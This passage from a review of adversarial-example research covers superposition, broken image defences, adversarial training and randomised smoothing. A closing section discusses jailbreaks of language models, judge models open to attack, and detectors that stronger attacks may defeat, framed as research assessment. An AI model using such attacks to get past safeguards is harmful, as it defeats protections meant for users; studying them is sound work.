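For real networks, they compared versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can measure superposition in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks better, which suggests less superposition. But adversarial training should also make a network discard non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. Having fewer features would make a network's outputs easier to rebuild whether or not superposition had caused its fragility, so this result fits both explanations.

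#### Predicting the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tried to predict what an attack would look like. In their artificial task, each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network must compress the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes. They could recalculate the correct label after every attack, so they counted an error only when the network's answer differed from the recalculated label.

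If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions that the network reads for the original class and the target class, the best ℓ2 perturbation points along

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The attack changes the evidence for an unrelated class whenever that class's direction overlaps with wₜ − wₛ. Perturbations found by PGD were almost parallel to the predicted direction, with a cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is partly expected, because PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear network is built from these same directions.

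The tests that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. When the researchers kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

They also used superposition to explain why attacks transfer between networks. In a task with seven classes and two dimensions, they varied which inputs tended to occur together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of inputs raised this to 33%, and a pattern of correlations that fixed the order of all seven classes raised it to 98%. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack,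 because rotation doesn't change how much any two directions overlap.

This differs from Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer. The networks in the 5% case had learned the same task from the same distribution, with the same useful features, but attacks did not transfer between them. Shared features are not enough for attacks to transfer if the networks store those features differently.

The evidence from photographs is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how strongly each perturbation would push towards the uninvolved classes, then compared the predictions with the measured effects. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions,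 clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under light weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.79 when the penalty was 20 times as strong.

Overlap between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions for its classes. Features in earlier layers may still interfere with each other, but these experiments did not measure that in detail. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

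### Patterns in the data or any remaining error?

The sphere theorem requires only that a network still make some errors, whatever their cause, while Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to particular patterns that help a network to be accurate. On both views, removing a network's adversarial examples would change how it handles ordinary inputs. The results from Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task fit both views. Compressing the classes creates interference but also stops the network from solving the task perfectly, so adversarial examples could disappear at full width either because there is less interference or because there are fewer errors.

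The concentric spheres show that errors can lie close to most inputs without being caused by any useful pattern in the data. The on-sphere attack changes only a point's direction from the centre, which contains no information about the label. The attack's perturbations therefore can't contain a real pattern from the data, so the errors it finds are bugs in Nakkiran's sense.

For photographs, the relabelling experiment is evidence that perturbations do contain real patterns. The sphere theorem doesn't explain why a network could learn to recognise cats from perturbations that cause another network's errors. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that concentration of measure can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on the same data.

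The views also differ on how accuracy affects robustness. On the spheres, a more accurate classifier's errors can be farther from a typical point, and a perfect classifier has no errors. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the most accurate classifier is fragile even with unlimited data, because its accuracy depends on features that an attacker can reverse.

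## Have defence papers advanced the understanding of adversarial examples?

Most defence papers have a practical aim, but a defence can also test an explanation of adversarial examples. If steep gradients or unnatural inputs cause a network's errors, a defence that removes them should also remove the errors. Melamed and colleagues' result is an example, because shrinking the leftover weights, the suspected cause, made the network harder to fool.

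A defence may fail because its hypothesis about what causes adversarial examples is wrong, or because it never removed the supposed cause. Both happened in the main families of defences.

### Smoothing the network

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that attacks work because small changes to an input can sharply change a network's output. They partly blamed training labels, which push the network towards full confidence in one class even when an image is ambiguous. Their remedy, defensive distillation, uses softer labels.

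A network computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Papernot and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as labels for a second network of the same design. A digit that could be a 7 or a 1 might have the label "60% 7, 40% 1". They trained the second network at the same temperature and set T back to 1 when using it.

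If the hypothesis was right and the method worked, the nearest adversarial example should have moved farther away. The success rate of the attacks of the time did fall, from 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a different reason for the fall. Training at a high temperature, T, makes the scores very large. If T is 20 during training and the correct class's score exceeds the only other class's by 100, the network's confidence is 99.3%. With T back at 1, the probability of the wrong class is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A computer rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, and the gradient that an attacker needs almost disappears. Changing T doesn't move the decision boundary, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which one is largest.

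Once Carlini and Wagner had corrected for the distilled network's large scores, a standard attack fooled it on 96.4% of MNIST images. In a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they built stronger attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. The distillation temperature had no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

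Defensive distillation never tested its hypothesis, because it flattened the gradient that an attacker computes without making the classifier's answers any more stable.

### Breaking linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks' nearly linear behaviour, in which many tiny changes add up. Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 to break that linearity at the input. The encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to a value leave its code unchanged.

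A short calculation suggests why this need not help. Suppose that the colour values are spread evenly and the attacker may shift each by 0.031. The thresholds are 0.1 apart, so about 31% of the values can cross one in the direction the attacker wants. Each crossing changes one of ten entries. On average, a value's code therefore moves by 3.1% of its full range, exactly as far as the value itself moves without the encoding. (Rounding did help on MNIST, where few pixels lie near a threshold.)

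On CIFAR-10, the encoding appeared to give a robust accuracy of 50% alone and 80% with adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reduced these figures to 0% and 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. This approximation would have worked poorly if the network's output had changed abruptly from one code to the next. Its success is therefore mild evidence that the network was still close to linear over several steps of the encoding, as Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest.

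### Returning inputs to the data manifold

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, moving each input back onto it should restore the right answer. *PixelDefend* uses a model of natural images to look for the most probable image near the input, then classifies that image. It reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%, and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

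Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a trained generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, so its robust accuracy would be 0%. The actual defence searches for the closest image imperfectly and often disturbed the adversarial examples by accident. A different attack succeeded against it only 45% of the time, but the remaining protection came from the inaccurate search rather than from the generator's manifold.

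This failure is relevant to why adversarial examples exist because it is direct evidence that classifiers make errors on a learned manifold. That is consistent with the on-sphere attack and with Stutz and colleagues' experiments, although a generator's images only approximate natural ones.

A simpler defence tests the related idea that attacks exploit directions in which natural images hardly vary. Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the first few principal components of each MNIST digit, which leaves the attacker no other directions to use. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the method on 26 small, fully connected networks. Keeping 25 of the 784 components made the network nearly three times harder to fool than keeping them all, which supports the idea somewhat, but the network was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional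 network. Projecting the digits onto the same components before giving them to a convolutional network didn't improve robustness at all, so the low-variance directions were not the main source of that type of network's fragility on MNIST.

### Detecting a statistical mark

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. This can work only if adversarial examples differ from natural images in some way that an attacker can't remove. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Six of the detectors were much less effective than reported even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present.

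One detector relied on the finding that adversarial digits differ from ordinary ones in their last principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the black border around MNIST digits. The border pixels are almost always exactly zero, so the last components consist mainly of those pixels. A typical attack makes the border slightly grey, but an attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared in CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

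Another detector flagged an image as adversarial if its representation in the network's last hidden layer was unusual compared with those of training images from the class the network had chosen. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example scored as more typical than the original image 80% of the time. A general statistical test for differences between two collections of images also failed to distinguish the CIFAR-10 test images from their adversarial versions, even when it used all 10,000 of each.

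Training a network to detect adversarial examples worked better at first. One such detector caught 98.5% of adversarial MNIST images made by an attacker who didn't know about it. When the attacker took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 size of the changes to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

The detectors had mostly learned to recognise patterns specific to particular attacks. Gilmer and colleagues, in their July 2018 paper on the rules of the game, explained why this is possible. An attacker who has to commit to a method first produces a fixed distribution of images, which a defender can learn to recognise, but there is no fixed distribution to learn if the attacker can respond to the detector. The sphere theorem also gives a reason to expect that no feature identifies adversarial images regardless of the attack.

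### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Distillation and thermometer encoding looked strong for the same reason. Attacks need a useful gradient, and both defences hid it. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated", or obscured, gradients, and found three ways in which it happens:

- a step in the computation has no slope, or rounding errors spoil it
- the defence acts at random, so the gradient differs each time
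- the defence repeats a computation so often that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit

None of these moves the errors away from the inputs. An attacker can still find them by approximating the gradient, averaging over the randomness, or searching without a gradient.

A researcher can prove that a defence fails with one successful attack, but proving that it works means showing that no allowed change to the input fools the network. A failed attack rules out very few of those changes. If the attack was unsuitable, its failure barely helps to distinguish a truly robust network from a fragile one with obscured gradients, because both would survive it.

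A defence may be obscuring gradients if an attack with many steps does worse than an attack with one, if an attacker with full access to the network does worse than one without it, or if any attack fails when it may change the image without limit. Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat their absence as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences with obscured gradients pass every check.

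An attack that appears to run normally is little evidence of how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD against small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The average loss and the stability of the gradient's direction followed similar paths in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

### The record of broken defences

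Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. The papers proposing them gave evidence, but no proof, that the defences resisted attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on obscured gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | Data | Robust accuracy as first reported | Robust accuracy found by Athalye and colleagues |
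|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image compression, patching and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | about 46% | 47% |

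Both methods whose results held up were forms of adversarial training. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the network had been trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

Researchers then increasingly tested new defences against attacks designed specifically for them. Almost none were tested this way in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas. Using existing techniques, they substantially reduced the robust accuracy of all thirteen, most of them to the level of an undefended or baseline model. The original tests had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence, or had maximised a quantity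 that didn't correspond to a successful attack.

Only two of the 22 methods in these two studies kept their originally reported robustness. Tramèr and colleagues don't dismiss the ideas behind the other 20, since a better version of one might still help.

The failures also provide little evidence for one theory of the cause over another. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so that a tiny change to the input switches many units on or off and the gradient becomes useless. It was designed to block attacks that use gradients and was not based on any account of why the errors exist. We would expect such a defence to fail whether the errors come from concentration of measure, non-robust features or superposition.

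### The 2018 critique

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues made a more basic complaint, which would apply even to defences that worked. Well over fifty papers had adopted the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small ε. The papers usually presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues found no real system whose attackers were bound by such rules. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer writes a message from scratch and has no reason to keep it close to an earlier one.

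Under more realistic rules, an attacker can also wait for the classifier to misclassify a natural image, which the critique calls the test set attack. This attack works against any classifier that makes errors on natural images, and it works more often if a defence increases those errors. The critique lists eleven defence papers whose methods increase error on clean test images.

On the spheres task, most networks' errors were already about as far from typical data points as their error rates allowed, so a defence that added errors would also bring them closer. Defences there have to reduce ordinary errors, and most of the defences that the critique reviewed did not reduce them on images.

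The critique noted that nobody had shown such a tight limit for image data, and the evidence now suggests that none exists. On MNIST, adversarial training increased the number of errors but moved them much farther away. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network makes more than twice as many errors on unaltered images as a good ordinary network, but its accuracy under attack is 47% instead of 0%. Extra test errors are a real drawback of a defence, but for images they don't prove that it has failed to increase robustness.

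The complaint about narrow rules has held up better. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was the most robust of its time to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed larger changes, but only to the background, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries. People can still read the digit in both cases. The network had learned to ignore one mathematically defined set of changes without learning what distinguishes one digit from another.

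#### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow, one of the critique's five authors, disagreed with part of it in the paper itself. The other authors held that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that, for security, the volume of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, shared by many models and repeatable by an attacker. For example, the one-step gradient attack produces a single point for each image. Together these points have no volume, yet they are very likely to contain an error.

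This objection also applies to security arguments based on the sphere theorem, because the theorem concerns how close errors are, not how easy they are to find.

In a footnote, Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic research that can reveal how deep networks work and where they fall short. The original small-perturbation problem was meant to be a toy problem that was easy to measure, and the hope was that its solution would carry over to harder problems. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly argues that robustness measures progress that accuracy alone would miss. Networks match or exceed people on some tasks, but small changes to the input can reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing, which suggests that they reach their decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

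### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst* loss small:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. For a linear classifier with two classes and ℓ∞ changes of up to ε, the inner problem has an exact solution. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write the loss on one example as

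ln(1 + exp(−y(w · x) + ε‖w‖₁))

where y is +1 or −1 and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the ordinary loss after the attacker has lowered the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument.

In the earlier example, a cat photograph has a score of +2, which an attacker can lower by 4.82. The ordinary loss is 0.13 and the adversarial loss is 2.88. Doubling every weight reduces the ordinary loss to 0.02, so ordinary training favours larger weights. But the doubling also raises the adversarial loss to 5.64, because the attack doubles in strength too. To lower the adversarial loss, the classifier has to get its score from a smaller total weight, by relying on coordinates that each carry a lot of evidence.

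A deep network has no such formula, so researchers approximate the inner maximum with PGD at each training step. If the attack often misses the worst change, the network learns to resist only the changes the attack finds, as happened with thermometer encoding.

The minimax problem also changes how training behaves. Feng and Paudice proved that, for linear classifiers on robustly separable data, gradient descent with any fixed step size approaches the direction with the widest margin under attack, whereas ordinary training approaches the one with the widest margin on clean data. Convergence is very slow. In one example with two training points, the distance from the ideal direction eventually shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. They also proved that, for any ε and any number of steps, some data set keeps the adversarial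 loss a fixed amount above its minimum. Slow convergence may therefore be part of why robust training is difficult, at least in simple models.

### What adversarial training revealed

#### Gradients that people can interpret

The gradient of an ordinary network's output, drawn as an image, usually looks like noise. After adversarial training, the gradient tends to be close to zero over much of the image and to highlight parts of the object, though nobody designed the method to do this.

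Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation of this sparsity for networks with one hidden layer. For some loss functions, adversarial training amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on how much the output can change within ε of each training point. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, networks trained with this penalty approach a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary loss. Among such classifiers, it minimises a combination of its complexity and the average ℓ1 norm of its gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

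A penalty of this kind favours gradients with many zeros. Suppose an input has the values 1 and 0.5, and a linear classifier needs a score of 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 have the smallest ℓ2 length, but their absolute values add up to 1.2. Weights of 1 and 0 lower that sum to 1.

The theorem predicts gradients with few large entries, but not that those entries will fall on the parts of an image that people consider important. Ilyas and colleagues' account helps explain why they would, because a network that can't rely on patterns that a small change would reverse has to use larger and more visible ones.

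#### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls substantially on test images. The effect appeared on several data sets and for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. In contrast, training an ordinary network for longer than necessary usually does little harm to its test accuracy.

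Stopping adversarial training at the right moment matched nearly all the gains reported for later refinements of the method. Many papers had therefore credited their own innovations with improvements that this much simpler change would have produced. The finding also fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness needs more data than accuracy, since a network with too little data begins to memorise it.

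#### The limits of scale

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with about 47% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. The error rates under attack and on clean images had both halved, so the ratio between them stayed at about 4.2. Robustness and clean accuracy improved together in this comparison, though two networks are too few to establish a general rule.

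The leading network came from Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which also compared networks' errors with people's. They measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic training images. Their fitted curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and going far beyond the current record by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

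They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels, so a change of ε = 8/255 doesn't always preserve the true label in these tiny photographs. This accounts for some of the network's remaining errors, but most are still real mistakes, because its accuracy is well below the human level. The 90% limit is also an extrapolation for one style of training, while the half-space estimate of intrinsic robustness concerns every possible classifier.

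### Randomised smoothing

If a defence comes with a proof, no attack can break it using the changes the proof covers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a proof that works for any classifier f, however complicated. The method builds a smoothed classifier g, which makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them with f, and returns the most common answer.

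Suppose that f answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies of an image x, with p above one half. The guarantee is that g answers "cat" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. The derivation has four steps.

1. Let S be the set of all images that f labels "cat". Noise centred on x lands in S with probability p. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the centre of the noise by δ, and wants it to land in S less than half the time.

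2. Nothing is known about the shape of S, so assume the worst. For an image u, compare its probability density under the moved noise with its density under the original noise. The ratio is exp((δ · (u − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²), which depends only on how far u lies from x in the direction of δ. The images that become least likely after the move are those farthest back in that direction.

3. The worst S therefore consists of everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. To hold a share p of the original noise, the boundary has to lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) in front of x.

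4. The attacker's change brings the centre closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of noise in S is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For any other shape of S, the share of "cat" answers falls no faster, so the guarantee holds.

The table gives the guarantee for CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25. The guaranteed ℓ∞ change is the ℓ2 figure divided by √3,072 (about 55.4).

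| Share of noisy copies with the same label | Guaranteed ℓ2 change | Guaranteed ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.3/255 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1.5/255 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 2.7/255 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 3.6/255 |

More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the image harder to recognise. To cover the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 with 99% agreement, σ would have to be about 0.75 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a typical photograph shifts each colour value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, so if g is wrong about the original image, it will give the same wrong answer for nearby images.

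The same formula appears in Ford and colleagues' upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, with p as the share of noisy copies that the classifier labels correctly. A flat boundary is the extreme case in both results. A set with a flat boundary grows least in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality behind their limit, and loses the most probability when the noise moves in the smoothing proof.

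The same geometry thus limits the robustness of f on noisy images and guarantees some robustness for g on the original image. It also supports a version of the idea behind defensive distillation, that a classifier resists small changes to its input if its output changes slowly. Averaging over noise makes the output change slowly, whereas raising the temperature in distillation only hid how quickly it changed.

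### Are studies of language models adding to understanding?

Much of the field has moved from image classifiers to language models, where one of the main subjects is jailbreaks, inputs that lead a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper published at the ICML conference in 2026, that this research could go another decade without meaningful progress. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had led much of the work that broke earlier defences.

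They compare jailbreaks of language models with attacks on image classifiers, which have a clear limit, such as 8/255 per colour value, and a clear measure of success. A jailbreak can be any text. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" text, so researchers often use another language model as the judge, which can itself be wrong or open to attack. Text also can't change by tiny amounts, which makes gradients less useful, and people still find better attacks by hand than automatic methods do. Companies update many leading models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

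Several recent defences may also be repeating old mistakes. They look inside a language model for patterns that precede harmful output. Rando and colleagues point out that similar methods seemed able to detect adversarial images until stronger attacks defeated them.

They also consider the opposing view that the field has finally taken on real security problems and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that resistance to typical attacks may have improved, but see little improvement against the worst ones. They see at least two good reasons to do this research, finding real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and think a paper should state which one it serves. They recommend that work aimed at understanding focus on narrow, exactly defined problems.

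The position rests on case studies, which don't measure how much anyone has learned. But it fits the history of image defences, where researchers published mistaken results for years even though the problem was exactly defined. The remedy Rando and colleagues propose largely agrees with Goodfellow's dissent, since both hold that a toy problem is useful to science if researchers treat it as one.

### Which papers added to understanding?

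Papers that proposed a new defence and reported that existing attacks failed against it mostly added to the list of methods. Their tests couldn't distinguish a robust network from one with obscured gradients, so the results weren't evidence for any hypothesis about why adversarial examples exist, even a sound one such as the hypothesis behind distillation.

Researchers learned more from the papers that broke these defences, mainly about how to measure robustness. A few of the findings also concern the cause of adversarial examples. For instance, some of the images a generator produces are themselves adversarial, and one supposed sign of an attack was just the black border around MNIST digits.

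Adversarial training has contributed the most, although it began as a practical method and doesn't explain why ordinary networks are fragile. It showed that a network can learn considerable robustness from real photographs, and it gave researchers robust networks to compare with fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues needed a robust network to build their data sets of robust features, and experiments testing which changes fool people also relied on robust networks. Randomised smoothing has a narrower value, because it proves exactly how stability under noise becomes resistance to attack but doesn't explain why ordinary networks are so unstable in noise.

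We usually learn little from refinements that raise a leaderboard score by a point or two, because they change several things at once. The studies of robust overfitting and of scale were more informative because they varied one factor at a time and measured its effect. Researchers could do the same with a new defence by measuring whether it has removed the supposed cause of the errors before testing whether the errors have gone.
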